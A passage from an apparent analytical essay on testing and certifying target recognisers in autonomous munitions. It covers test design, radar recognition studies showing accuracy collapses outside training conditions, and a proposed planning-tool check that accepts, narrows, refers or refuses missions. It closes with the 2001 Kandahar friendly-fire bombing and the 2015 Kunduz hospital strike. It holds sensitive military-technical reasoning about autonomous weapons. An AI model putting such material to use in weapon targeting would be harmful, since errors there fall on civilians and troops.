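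At ten passes per combination, that makes 180 passes, about what the invented team flew. Sixty would be over snow, and if all 60 are free of errors, the error rate over snow is below 5 percent, averaged over the six snowy combinations. Snow together with a shallow angle gets only 20 passes, so if those are free of errors, the bound is 14 percent. There are 270 ways to pick levels for three of the five conditions, and 18 combinations can include at most 180 of them, so the testers may never see snow, a shallow angle and a net together.

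The saving therefore depends on the assumption that a combination of three conditions causes no problems of its own. This assumption is questionable for a recogniser, which may cope when a net hides part of a vehicle or when a shallow angle hides another part, but not when both happen at once.

Testers can also work in rounds. They fly a few widely spaced combinations, see where the error rate changes, and concentrate the next flights there. For the invented munition, most of the second round would go between 30 and 45 degrees. This finds the edge of the envelope with fewer flights, provided the first round did not miss a region of high error between its test points. The guidebook also suggests Bayesian statistics, which let testers combine new results with earlier knowledge, such as results from an older version of the recogniser. This works only to the extent that the old results apply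 to the new version.

A computer can simulate 14,337 passes overnight, but completing them without an error only bounds the error rate in the simulated world. Whether that bound holds over a real valley depends on how well the simulation reproduces what the sensor would receive, including details such as the temperature of old snow on a warm engine deck. The Department of Defense's guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against relying on it too much. It advises testers to run the weapon's actual software inside the simulation where they can, and to compare both the average and the spread of the results with those from live flights.

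For a large simulation, the guidebook also describes surrogate models, simplified formulas that predict what the full simulation would produce. An envelope built this way relies on a formula that approximates the simulation, which itself approximates the flight. Each approximation can be checked only where there are results to compare it with.

Radar researchers have studied the differences between simulated and real images for years. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) presents a training method meant to make recognisers trained on synthetic radar images work on measured ones. One of its experiments changes both the viewing angle and the individual tank between training and testing, and the paper reports that each change significantly alters how the target looks to the radar. The method reduces the loss of accuracy. Shaya would let simulated images fill gaps in a library, but adds that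 they still differ from measured ones and need their own controls.

Simulation is better suited to choosing which conditions to test in flight. If the simulated recogniser fails at 40 degrees over wet ground, the testers can fly ten real passes in those conditions. If the real recogniser succeeds, they have evidence that the simulation is inaccurate there.

### How recognisers behave outside their training conditions

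How much these assumptions matter depends on how quickly a recogniser's accuracy falls when conditions change. The longest public record concerns synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground as the aircraft moves. In the late 1990s, two US military research bodies released MSTAR, a set of these radar images showing ten military vehicles. In the standard test, researchers train a recogniser on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizon and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Deep networks now identify about 99 percent of the test images correctly.

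Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, pointed out that a recogniser that matches targets against measured examples is limited to the situations in its reference database. They preferred recognisers that predict what a target would look like in a new situation. Modern networks also learn mostly from examples, so the same warning applies to them.

*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, collected results from methods trained at an angle of 17 degrees. Their accuracy averaged about 98 percent at 30 degrees and about 76 percent at 45, where individual methods ranged from 36 to 92 percent. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) likewise reports 96.4 percent at 30 degrees for an ordinary deep network and 98.4 percent for its own method. Accuracy was barely affected by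 a 13-degree change in angle but fell sharply with a 28-degree change, so tests that stopped at 30 degrees would not have revealed the drop at 45.

Differences within a class have a smaller effect, at least when the training images include them. The survey found an average accuracy of 99.1 percent when researchers used one version each of the BMP-2 and the T-72, and 96.5 percent when they used all the main versions in both training and testing. Worrell, Parker and Bryant reported that the radar signatures of some vehicles varied enough between versions to make recognition difficult. An envelope for "T-72" should therefore record which T-72s the testers used.

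But all these figures are hard to trust because each vehicle's images in MSTAR share a background, which a recogniser can learn. Researchers noticed this flaw in 2004. Shaya repeated the test with a modern network after blanking out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

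Shaya then ran the same test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger set of radar images covering 40 types of civilian vehicle, four viewing angles and five kinds of scene. With the vehicles blanked out, the network scored 63 percent, against 2.5 percent for guessing. Shaya also trained the network on vehicles parked on sandstone and bare soil, where it scored 97 percent, and tested it on the same types of vehicle around a factory, in a town and in woodland, where it scored 23 percent. Blanking out the background instead of the vehicle raised the score in the new scenes to 31 percent, so the background had been causing some of the errors. A larger model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 17 percent.

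This affects which conditions belong in an envelope. Because radar works through cloud and darkness, an engineer might reasonably have left scenery off the list. Tests at the site where the team collected its training images would have supported that choice, because the recogniser scores well there for the wrong reason.

In a separate experiment, Shaya trained the network on 230 images of each vehicle every time and varied only the viewing angles. The network's score averaged 57 percent at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Adding more training angles did not help when the number of images stayed the same. Distance from a training angle was only a rough guide to performance, since scores at 15 degrees ranged from 37 to 73 percent and were lowest at the steepest angle. A single rule allowing use "within 15 degrees of a tested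 angle" would have permitted operation at both ends of that range.

On MSTAR, by contrast, recognisers lost almost no accuracy when the angle changed by 13 degrees. The MSTAR test at 30 degrees involves only three or four vehicle types, which are far easier to tell apart than 40, and the shared backgrounds may also have helped. Whatever the reason, an army cannot rely on an angle limit measured on someone else's recogniser.

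Shaya's most awkward finding for planners is that completing the training library for most vehicle types made recognition of the rest worse. The network trained on 30 types of vehicle at both 15 and 60 degrees, and on ten other types at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees it recognised the 30 types 69 percent of the time and the ten types 9 percent of the time. Had training included none of the 40 types at 60 degrees, the score would have been 22 percent. The network misidentified nine in ten images of the ten types as one of the 30, apparently because it had learned to classify anything seen from 60 degrees as one of the types in its training images from that angle.

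A tester who tried only some of the classes at 60 degrees could easily conclude that the recogniser works at 60 degrees, so an envelope should record results for each target class separately. It should also record how the recogniser treats objects outside its library, such as the tractors. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident, but the experiments only counted the names the network gave and did not report confidence scores. The network also could not answer "unknown", and a recogniser with that option might have done better.

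Shaya proposes a remedy that does not require a better neural network. The software would calculate how far the viewing angle is from that of the nearest training image in each candidate class, and refer the decision to a human analyst if the distance is large. This check is a validity envelope with one condition. A weapon without a radio link cannot consult an analyst, so the comparison would have to happen before launch.

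These results come from a preprint that relies mainly on one type of network and fairly small training sets. Every image contained exactly one vehicle, so the experiments did not measure how often a recogniser mistakes something else, such as a shed, for an armoured vehicle. The percentages should not be applied to thermal cameras or to fielded weapons, whose recognisers may have been trained on far more data. But a recogniser can evidently go from excellent to useless after a change of scenery that a person would barely notice, so it is risky to assume that performance varies smoothly between tested conditions.

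### How an envelope goes out of date

An envelope applies only to one version of the recogniser and one sensor. For example, a heat camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a 20-degree field of view shows a seven-metre vehicle at 1,000 metres as about 13 pixels long. If the manufacturer switches to a 30-degree lens, the vehicle shrinks to about 8 pixels, and a limit of "up to 1,000 metres" now permits use at an image size the testers never tried. A limit in pixels would handle the change of lens better than one in metres, though a new sensor can also differ in noise and focus.

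Retraining is harder to allow for because nothing visible changes. If engineers add a thousand pictures of snow, the recogniser will probably improve over snow, but it may get worse at telling tractors from armour in summer, and only a test can show whether it has. Scaleout says it can adapt a model to new terrain within a day, which is much faster than any test range could retest it. Even the 180-pass design takes 30 hours of flying at ten minutes a pass.

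Engineers can save time by running recordings of the earlier flights through the new version of the recogniser. This would catch most cases in which the new version does worse at something the recogniser used to do well. It can't extend the envelope to conditions nobody recorded, and it stops being a fair test once the recordings are in the training set. It also gradually becomes unfair if engineers keep choosing whichever version does best on the same recordings.

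The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that keeps learning in the field. It gets stuck on fallen branches, learns to avoid brown surfaces, and then avoids all brown ground. For a weapon that does not learn after launch, the envelope file should name the exact recogniser and sensor it describes, with a digital signature to tie them together.

A signature does not help when the enemy finds a new way to hide. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) raises this possibility for weapons that recognise faces or postures. Suppose the enemy welds metal cages over the turrets of three tanks in ten, and the invented recogniser finds only half of the caged ones. Its overall detection rate falls from 90 percent to 78 percent. The envelope is now wrong, even though the software version has not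 changed and every listed condition is still within range.

Someone outside the program has to notice this. Intelligence staff could withdraw an envelope when they receive reports of a new kind of cage, or the file could carry an expiry date so that someone has to review it every few months. Field data would help, and the guidebook calls for continued testing and monitoring after a weapon enters service. That is difficult with an expendable munition, because it destroys its sensor recordings when it attacks, and no copy exists if it flew without a radio link.

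An army may also change how it uses the weapon. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Those crews could judge for themselves whether the new technique worked, but with an autonomous weapon testers have to provide the evidence, and they will usually provide it later than the commander wants.

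### Certifying one task at a time

The authority in the January story approved the munition as a whole, so the approval had no place to record that its performance was good in summer and unknown in winter. US test practice has been moving towards narrower approvals. In the US Air Force handbook *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, Livermore and Leonard (2020) treat autonomy as a property of a particular task over a particular period, not of an entire aircraft. They also suggest that testers borrow from pilot training, since the software does work that a pilot used to do.

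The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook develops this into task-based certification. Testers break a mission into tasks, set measures such as accuracy and safety for each one, and try the system in realistic scenarios. The system can then enter service for the tasks it has passed and add others as it matures. Under the guidebook, the authority would withhold certification for tasks in which the system has not proved trustworthy enough.

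Withholding the certificate assigns the burden of proof correctly for a recogniser, because the planner has no certificate for conditions where the recogniser failed or was not tested until someone produces better evidence.

It is still unclear how much evidence is enough. The guidebook's account of task-based certification gives no error rate, confidence level or number of trials, and it states that judging complex tasks can be subjective. A task can also be defined misleadingly. For example, the invented munition has passed "find armoured vehicles" if only the summer flights are counted. To serve as a row in an envelope, a certificate has to include the conditions, as in "find armoured vehicles over dry ground, without nets, from at least 41 degrees".

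Such certificates would have given the January planner's software a list of tested conditions to check the mission against. After testing through a winter on a northern range, the testers could also have added to that list without revisiting their conclusions about July.

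## How a planning tool would compare a mission with the limits

The software needs a list of tested conditions, and it also has to work out which conditions a mission will meet. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) contrasts two imagined programmes. In one, flight-planning software calculates a route from fixed inputs such as fuel, weight and weather, and a reviewer only has to confirm that the calculation is correct. In the other, people use AI for targeting and must recognise when it is operating outside expected conditions. The paper finds that the standard paperwork for buying military software does not clearly provide for this kind of monitoring. Checking a mission against the validity envelope would reduce part of the job to a calculation, but only for conditions that someone can look up or predict.

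### Four steps from plan to verdict

A planning tool could compare a mission with the limits in four steps. This sequence is a proposal, because no public document describes such a check for a weapon. Each step does have a counterpart in work on robots, cars or military weather forecasts.

1. Read the plan. The tool takes the target classes, altitude, search area and time window from the draft, and finds the envelope for that version of the recogniser, that sensor and each target class. *Prävention und Beseitigung von Fehlerursachen im Kontext von unbemannten Fahrzeugen* (2024), a German work on faults in unmanned vehicles, argues that someone or something must verify plans before the mission, especially plans that people have written by hand.
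2. Derive the expected conditions. The tool divides the search area into squares and the time window into short slots, then works out the ground, sun, weather and viewing angle for each combination. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a similar step for army staffs, in which software adds weather to layers of terrain data to make one map of the operational area.
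3. Compare them with the envelope. This requires the plan and the envelope to use the same terms. The standard ISO 34503, from ISO (2023), organises operating conditions for automated driving into a hierarchy, and the standards body ASAM publishes OpenODD, a format in which programs can read and exchange them.
4. Return a verdict, which is to accept, narrow, refer or refuse. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose something close to this for robots and software agents that run on language models. Their first check answers "ok", "clarify" or "deny", and a later one can cut a plan down.

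If the tool accepts a plan, it produces the mission file. If it narrows a plan, it offers a smaller one that lies wholly inside the envelope, which the planner can accept or reject. It refers a plan to a named person when it lacks the information to decide, and refuses a plan when no useful part of it lies inside the envelope. Whether a refusal should block the file or only warn the planner is a separate choice.

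The second step has to cover everywhere the weapon might go, not just the planned route. According to the German work, unmanned vehicles find their own way to a waypoint and steer round obstacles, so they depart slightly from even a correct plan. A loitering munition has much more freedom because it chooses its own path inside the search area, so the step has to cover every square of that area and every altitude the mission file permits.

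The US Army's weather aid MyWIDA already does something like the third step for aircraft and other equipment. According to *The Next Generation of Weather Impacts Decision Aids*, by Shirkey, Brandt and colleagues, it compares forecasts with each system's limits and displays the worst result anywhere in the area for each forecast period. A planning tool should use the worst result when deciding whether to accept a whole plan. To narrow a plan, it needs the result for each square, because otherwise one bad square would rule out all the others. MyWIDA also shows the results for each square on a map.

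### Known, forecast and unknown conditions

*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models do operational planning, describes the stage at which a military staff separates facts it can rely on, assumptions it must make to keep planning, and information the commander still needs. An assumption that someone writes down as a fact at this stage carries through to the rest of the plan. Operating conditions divide in much the same way, into those known when the mission is planned, those in a forecast, and those nobody can look up.

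The target class, the season, the type of ground on the map and the height of the sun are all known at planning, so a tool can enforce limits on them with simple calculations. If the invented munition flies at 1,000 metres and the tests support viewing angles of at least 41 degrees, it must ignore anything more than about 1,150 metres ahead. The tool can calculate the height of the sun from the date, time and place, but a careful programmer would also account for terrain, because a ridge 300 metres high and 1.5 kilometres to the west shades the valley floor once the sun drops below about 11 degrees.

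Even for these conditions, the tool's comparison is only as accurate as its map. A map drawn before the war may show a village that is now rubble. Rubble is not the open ground the testers flew over, but it is not quite the built-up ground they left out either.

The tool can only estimate cloud, wind and snow, because it gets them from forecasts. If it simply checks the most likely value against the limit, the result won't show how close the two are. Shirkey (2009), in *Risk Levels for Rule-Based Weather Decision Aids*, criticises an earlier army aid for rules of this sort, which change abruptly at a threshold. Under one of his sample rules, visibility between one and five kilometres impairs the search for targets. On his curve for thermal cameras looking at an idle tank in ground fog, the detection range is 34 percent of its maximum at one kilometre and 72 percent at five, so the rule gives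 the same yellow rating to conditions across which detection range roughly doubles.

A better tool would calculate the chance that conditions will fall outside the envelope and compare it with a maximum set by the army. Bensalem and colleagues define such a score, the probability that the state of the world lies outside the permitted domain, and use it to choose safety margins. The limit should apply to all the forecast conditions together. Suppose the maximum is 10 percent, and the forecast gives an 8 percent chance of cloud below the munition's altitude and a 6 percent chance of rain on ground that the testers saw only when it was dry. Each passes separately, but the chance that at least one occurs is between 8 and 14 percent. It is probably near 8, because rain and low cloud tend to occur together, but software that has only the two separate figures should use 14 percent, which exceeds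 the maximum.

The verdict should still be a plain yes or no for each square. Bensalem and colleagues want identical inputs to produce identical verdicts, because random variation would make it hard to reconstruct why a plan passed. This is sound advice for a weapon, but it doesn't stop a planner from changing the inputs. MyWIDA can draw on more than one forecast model. A planner under pressure who had the same choice could try each model until her plan passed, so the army should choose the model in advance.

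Decoys, camouflage and the presence of civilians are among the unknown conditions. The plan can only rely on assumptions about them, and the tool should print each assumption on the plan with the date and the name of the person who made it. Reconnaissance can improve these assumptions. For example, photographs from the day before may show how many vehicles had camouflage nets, although that number may change by the time of the mission.

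The categories car engineers use roughly match these three kinds. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes OpenODD as sorting conditions into scenery, such as roads; environment, such as weather and lighting; and dynamic objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians. A planner can get most of the scenery from a map and the weather from a forecast, but can't know where pedestrians will be. A car detects them as it drives, but planning software can't observe the valley, so it has to assume what will be there.

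### When data are missing

A blank field is dangerous if the software fills it in without telling anyone. If the weather link is down and the field for ground condition defaults to "dry", a mission over snow would pass the check, and the record would show that ground condition had been checked.

The tool should therefore allow three results for each condition in each square: inside the envelope, outside it, or undetermined. A single condition outside the envelope rules out the square, even if information about other conditions is missing. In the January story, the 20-degree viewing angle would have ruled out the search even if nobody had known about the snow. If no condition is outside the envelope but at least one is undetermined, the square is undetermined too, and the tool refers the plan to someone who may be able to supply the missing information.

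The tool can sometimes use old records to fill a gap in the data. If the cloud forecast is missing, and past Augusts had cloud below 1,000 metres on one evening in five, the tool can estimate a 20 percent chance of low cloud. That is above the 10 percent maximum, so the plan still goes to a person, but she now has an estimate she can question. In a drier region, the same method might give 2 percent, and the mission would pass this check.

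The envelope can also have gaps, so its file needs a rule for whatever it doesn't mention. The rule could allow everything the file doesn't exclude, or only what it lists. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* notes that engineers using OpenODD can make this choice for the whole file or for a single condition. For test evidence, the stricter rule is right for the values of any listed condition. If the file lists "dry" and "wet" under ground, snow is outside the envelope. But applying that rule to the conditions themselves would stop every mission, because every file omits some conditions, such as pollen or the colour of barns. Someone has to decide which conditions matter before the software can detect that one is missing, and an engineer could easily leave one out, as the radar recogniser that had learned its vehicles' backgrounds shows.

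If the tool accepts plans with missing data, hurried planners will learn to leave fields empty, but if it rejects them, an enemy can ground the weapons by cutting the weather link. Referring incomplete plans to a person avoids both problems, provided that person answers within the few minutes available. A duty meteorologist could fill in missing data on cloud, but nobody at headquarters can tell whether there are nets on the tanks.

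### A worked mission

A planner wants the invented munition to search for armoured vehicles on a mid-August evening, in a valley at 50 degrees north that is four kilometres long and three wide. She sets the altitude at 1,000 metres and the time window from 17:30 to 18:30 local solar time. A village runs along the whole eastern end of the valley and extends up to 800 metres into the search area.

The testers flew only over open ground, so they have no results for built-up areas. They also never flew with the sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon. The sun's height belongs in the envelope because heat cameras lose contrast around dusk. On that date the sun falls to 10 degrees at about 18:04, about 70 minutes before sunset.

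The tool divides the valley into 192 squares with 250-metre sides and the hour into six ten-minute slots, which makes 1,152 combinations. The village touches the four easternmost columns of squares, so those 48 squares fail. The sun drops too low during the slot from 18:00 to 18:10, so that slot and the two after it also fail. That leaves 144 squares and three slots, or 432 combinations, which is 37.5 percent of what the planner asked for.

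| Part of the plan | Planner's draft | Limit from the tests | Plan the tool offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | Armoured vehicles | The envelope covers this class | Unchanged |
| Search area | 4 × 3 km, including the village | Open ground only | The western 3 × 3 km |
| Time window | 17:30 to 18:30 | Sun at least 10 degrees high | 17:30 to 18:00 |
| Altitude | 1,000 m | Viewing angle of at least 41 degrees | Unchanged, but the munition ignores vehicles more than 1,150 m ahead |
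| Cloud and rain | 5 percent chance of low cloud, 3 percent of wet ground | Combined chance of at most 10 percent | Unchanged, if the forecast is under three hours old at launch |
| Nets | Nothing entered | No nets | An intelligence officer must sign the assumption |

The tool enforced the limits on the village and the sun, and it estimated the weather. It could not enforce the limit on the nets and could only require a person's signature.

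The smaller plan is inside the envelope, but it may be useless. If the planner expects the armour to drive through the village at 18:15, the plan leaves out both the place and the time that matter to her. She could ask for an earlier launch, or cover the village with a weapon whose operator watches the video. The tool should offer the smaller plan and wait for her answer. If it shortened the window and produced the file without telling her, she would believe that a weapon was covering the road until 18:30.

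Narrowing gets more complicated when some squares stay valid longer than others. Suppose a ridge shades the western half of the area from 17:50. If the mission file can hold only one search area and one time window, the tool could offer the whole area until 17:50 or the eastern half until 18:00. Both options are valid and neither contains the other, so only the planner can decide whether the extra ten minutes matter more than the western half.

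Sometimes the tool can keep the area and restrict the camera. In the January story, the munition searched from 250 metres to stay under the cloud. At that altitude, a minimum angle of 41 degrees means ignoring everything more than about 290 metres ahead. The munition could still search, but would cover the valley so slowly that few planners would bother. (The snow would have ruled it out anyway.)

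### The formal version

Bensalem and colleagues write the narrowing step as a rule. Let p_U be a plan that has already passed a check on who ordered it and what the rules permit, and p_O the plan that comes out of the operational check:

p_O = p_U, if the operational domain is valid

p_O = f_ODD(p_U), otherwise

The function f_ODD restricts the plan to the valid part of the domain. It removes any parts of the plan that fall outside and leaves the plan unchanged if there are none. The paper's example is a care-home robot that must visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. A clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so the software blocks that visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is poorly lit, so the robot may use it only below a certain speed. The munition's limit of 1,150 metres ahead is the same kind of condition.

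They also give a rule for combining limits from different sources. The lowest numerical maximum applies, and so does every forbidden zone. A planning tool could combine the commander's and testers' limits this way, so that neither set loosens the other. If the commander bans attacks near a hospital and the tests rule out the village, the munition must stay away from both.

The formula doesn't specify how f_ODD should choose between several valid restricted plans, as with the shaded ridge, or what to do when what remains of the mission isn't worth flying. The work is also a position paper that sketches an architecture and illustrates it with estimates, without testing a working system. Its main argument still applies to weapons. Some safety claims depend only on the instructions and the rules, others on the state of the surroundings, and others on what the machine is doing at that moment,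 so no single check can verify them all. A planning tool runs before the weapon has observed anything, so it has to use a forecast, which somebody must later compare with what the weapon observes.

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) describes "value-aligned" domains for automated cars, which set out when a car may make trade-offs by itself, for instance between journey time and emissions. Each domain has three kinds of conditions that apply at different times: entry conditions must hold before the car begins, invariant conditions must hold throughout, and exit conditions end the car's authority and name who takes over. Each condition carries a required level of confidence.

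In the motorway example, the car may enter the domain if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds, and may stay in it as long as it does not plan to leave within 30. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20 percent longer. If the car predicts with 85 percent confidence that the delay will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it predicts with 70 percent confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control. The lower confidence threshold triggers the handover sooner, which is sensible where a late handover is more dangerous than an early one.

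For the August mission, the entry condition might be that the munition has fixed its position accurately and is over the western part of the valley. The invariants would be the sun at 10 degrees or higher, the viewing angle at 41 degrees or more, and dry ground. A planning tool can check all of these in advance for the whole time window, using exact figures for the sun and forecasts for the rain. The exit condition is harder to copy, because in Rakow and colleagues' approach control can always pass to another authority, such as the driver or a remote operator. A munition without a radio link cannot hand over control, so its exit condition must specify an action instead, such as ending the search at 18:00 and coming down in an empty field.

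### Risk questions that a program could answer

Planners can take some of their checks from existing work. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy by the research centre CNA, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) collected 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems. They drew the questions from hundreds of documents, some by supporters of autonomous weapons and some by opponents, and suggest that commanders use them as a checklist before an operation. A planning tool could turn several of their examples into calculations.

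| Question, shortened | What the tool could do |
|---|---|
| Did operational testing provide certified conditions for use? | Look for an envelope that matches the recogniser, sensor and target class |
| Are the rates of false positives and false negatives known and acceptable? | Compare the error rates in the envelope with the army's limits |
| Can the commander shorten the mission so that conditions stay uniform? | Find the longest time window inside the envelope |
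| Can the commander split a large area into smaller, uniform ones? | Group neighbouring squares that have the same conditions |
| Does the operator's choice of target expire during the mission? | Compare the time window with an expiry time |
| Will protected persons or objects be present? | Apply the list of no-attack zones, and record an assumption about everything else |

Splitting an area goes further than the narrowing in the August mission. Stumborg and colleagues suggest assigning one system to each part and programming it for the conditions there. The planner could send the invented munition to the fields and a weapon tested in towns to the village, if the army had one.

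Most of the 565 questions are poorly suited to planning software. Many concern how a manufacturer built the system, so the army can answer them once, when it buys the weapon. Others are about people. A planning program can't calculate, for example, whether commanders understand that a narrow AI system can be brittle. Stumborg and colleagues accept that using every question every time would be impractical. They want the commander's legal adviser to pick the relevant ones with help from technical staff, ideally long before the operation.

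A tired officer can tick "yes" to a question on paper without working anything out, which a calculation prevents. The tool should still show the questions it can't answer on the same screen, so that officers don't take a few green results to mean that every question has been satisfied.

### How often the check would be wrong

Bensalem and colleagues concede that an extremely cautious check could block every action and still count as safe. A check therefore can't be judged only by the share of bad plans it catches.

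Suppose planners submit 200 plans, 20 of which are outside the envelope, and a check that can only accept or refuse catches 90 percent of those 20 but wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 180. It refuses 18 bad plans and 18 good ones, so half of its refusals are wrong. It accepts 164 plans, two of which are outside the envelope. The check reduces the share of bad plans among those that go ahead from one in ten to about one in eighty, but it also delays 18 sound missions.

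A planner sees only the refusals, and about half of them are wrong. That share rises as planners learn the limits and submit fewer bad plans. If only four plans in 200 are bad, the same check catches three or four of them and wrongly refuses about 20 of the rest, so more than four in five refusals are wrong.

Most of the false refusals probably come from forecasts, since the tool can calculate the height of the sun almost exactly. Suppose that 12 of the 20 bad plans break a limit on a known condition, and the tool catches all of them without a false alarm. The other eight break a limit on the weather, and the tool catches six of them but wrongly refuses 18 good plans. The totals are the same as before, but all 18 false refusals are among the 24 based on forecasts. The tool could refuse the 12 outright and refer the 24 to a meteorologist.

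This works only if the tool shows the reason for each result. It could report "outside the envelope" because the map shows a village or because there is a one-in-seven chance of rain. Without the reason, a planner who has seen a few wrong refusals over rain may stop believing refusals over villages.

Any such check will miss plans that fall outside the tested envelope because of conditions it has no information about. If five of the 20 bad plans are outside the envelope because the enemy has put nets over its tanks, software with no information about nets can catch at most 15 of the 20, or 75 percent, even with better forecasts.

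All these rates are invented, and an army would have to measure its own. For weather, it could compare the forecast with the actual conditions for every plan, including the refused ones. For nets, it would need someone to look under the trees, because a refused mission produces no pictures.

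## Checks that existing planning tools already make

The four-step check is only a proposal, but planning software already checks missions against other kinds of limits. Most of these limits concern whether a weapon can reach its target and whether it is allowed to come down there. Planning for the Tomahawk cruise missile comes closest to a validity envelope, because analysts forecast whether the missile's software would recognise the ground in its camera images in a given season and light. The missile used these images to navigate, not to choose targets.

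### Launch acceptability regions

A launch acceptability region, or launch basket, is the set of positions from which a released weapon can still reach its target. *Mission Re-Planning for Standoff Weapons*, a 1997 conference paper by Henne and Baker, describes how planning software calculates one. The software simulates flights using a model of the weapon. A simple model tracks the weapon's position in three dimensions, and a fuller one also tracks its pitch, roll and yaw. With these simulations, the software can find the area from which a weapon will hit a given point from a chosen direction and at a chosen angle. It can also find where a weapon released at a given point could land.

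Suppose a glide bomb travels four kilometres forward for each kilometre it descends. Released 9,000 metres above the target, it can cover 36 kilometres in still air. At 200 metres a second the flight takes 180 seconds, so a headwind of 20 metres a second reduces its range by 3.6 kilometres, to 32.4. An aircraft 34 kilometres from the target is inside the region on a calm day but outside it in that wind, so even this check depends partly on a forecast.

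Henne and Baker describe software that displays the region but do not mention a lock on releases outside it. BAE Systems' *Mission management and precision engagement* lists the region among the company's planning functions but gives no detail about refusals or warnings. Blocking releases outside the region would do little harm, because engineers can predict a bomb's range well and nobody gains by dropping one that will fall short.

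The region does not cover what the weapon's seeker will see when it arrives. Henne and Baker consider weapons that find their own targets the hardest to re-plan, because planners have to model the target and work out how it will look in different weather, from different angles, through smoke or when partly destroyed. They describe this work as preparation for the seeker, and it does not produce a limit that software could check a plan against.

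### Impact zones

An anti-radiation missile can measure the direction of a radar signal much more accurately than the distance to the radar. If the radar switches off, the missile may carry on and hit something else. A missile that also has satellite navigation can estimate where it will land and compare that point with the permitted and forbidden zones planners have marked. Manufacturers publish little about what happens when the strongest signal comes from inside a forbidden zone, but the only safe response is to abandon the attack.

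These zones, like the search area that aircrew set for Brimstone, restrict where the missile lands but not what it hits there. An airport's civilian radar inside a permitted zone is still at risk. A check on zones also requires the right target coordinates and an up-to-date list of places to avoid. In Afghanistan, crewed US aircraft made one disastrous attack with the wrong coordinates and another without the list.

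### The bomb that hit its own side

On 5 December 2001 an American air controller north of Kandahar used a satellite-navigation receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position. The battery died shortly after he entered them, according to a Pentagon source in a Washington Post account relayed by Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002). He changed the battery but did not re-enter the coordinates. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* explains that the receiver automatically displayed its own position after a battery change. He passed that position to a B-52 bomber as the target.

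The bomber dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb, which exploded about 100 metres from the troops. *Third U.S. Service Member Succumbs to 'Friendly Fire' Wounds* (Rhem, 2001) gives the official count of three Americans killed and 19 injured. *Defense Department Report, December 5* also lists five Afghan fighters killed. The explosion also injured Hamid Karzai, who was soon to become Afghanistan's interim leader.

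The receiver had replaced a missing value with a plausible one, much as poorly designed planning software might enter "dry" for the ground when the weather link is down. The receiver already had its own position, so it could have calculated with a single subtraction that the target was zero metres away. No controller wants to target their own position, so the software could safely have refused to display it as a target.

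A wider limit is harder to justify. Troops about to lose a fight may ask for a bomb a few hundred metres from their own trench, and software that rejected every target within a kilometre of them would block the strike when they most needed it. In that range, a warning that displays the distance makes more sense.

### The Kunduz hospital

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired for 29 minutes on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, had sent its coordinates to US and NATO commands four days earlier, and the US military had it on a no-strike list. *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015), by Campbell, the commander of US forces in Afghanistan, gives a count of 30 dead and 37 injured. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) gives a later toll of at least 42 dead.

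According to Campbell, the aircraft took off 69 minutes early to help troops under attack, without the normal briefing or the no-strike data. When those troops turned out not to need it, commanders sent it to support an Afghan raid in Kunduz. On the way its electronics failed, so it could no longer send video or messages. The crew then thought someone had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles from the target, where some of the sensors were less accurate.

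The controller on the ground gave the crew the correct coordinates for the building the Afghans meant to raid. At that distance, the aircraft's system placed the coordinates in an open field, so the crew looked for a large building nearby that fitted the description and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its usual orbit, the system placed the coordinates on the right building, but the crew kept relying on the description.

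One minute before firing, the aircrew radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there knew where the hospital was and had access to the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched, a comparison that software could have made in well under a second. Campbell's statement lists the lack of a single system for checking proposed targets against the no-strike list as one of the contributing failures.

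The early take-off does not fully explain the missing data. The Washington Times (2016) reports that planners had already left the list out of the plan loaded onto the aircraft's computers, and quotes the investigation's finding that the list was "available but not considered". U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) recommended that the command's targeting procedure explain how to use the list, and specify how the intelligence systems should work together and which command was responsible for the main inputs.

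The remedy was to keep the no-strike database permanently loaded on aircraft. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) announced that this is now done before takeoff, so that crews depend less on communications afterwards. This is better than refusing to launch without the list, which would have delayed help for troops under attack. An army could store validity envelopes in the same way and update them between missions, so that an urgent launch would not have to wait for them.

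Even with a complete no-strike list, a planning tool would not have caught every version of this mistake. The coordinates in the request were correct, so a tool that checked only the planned target would have approved the request. The crew aimed at the wrong place, and catching that error required checking the aim point against the no-strike list just before firing. An autonomous weapon whose navigation drifts can fail in the same way.

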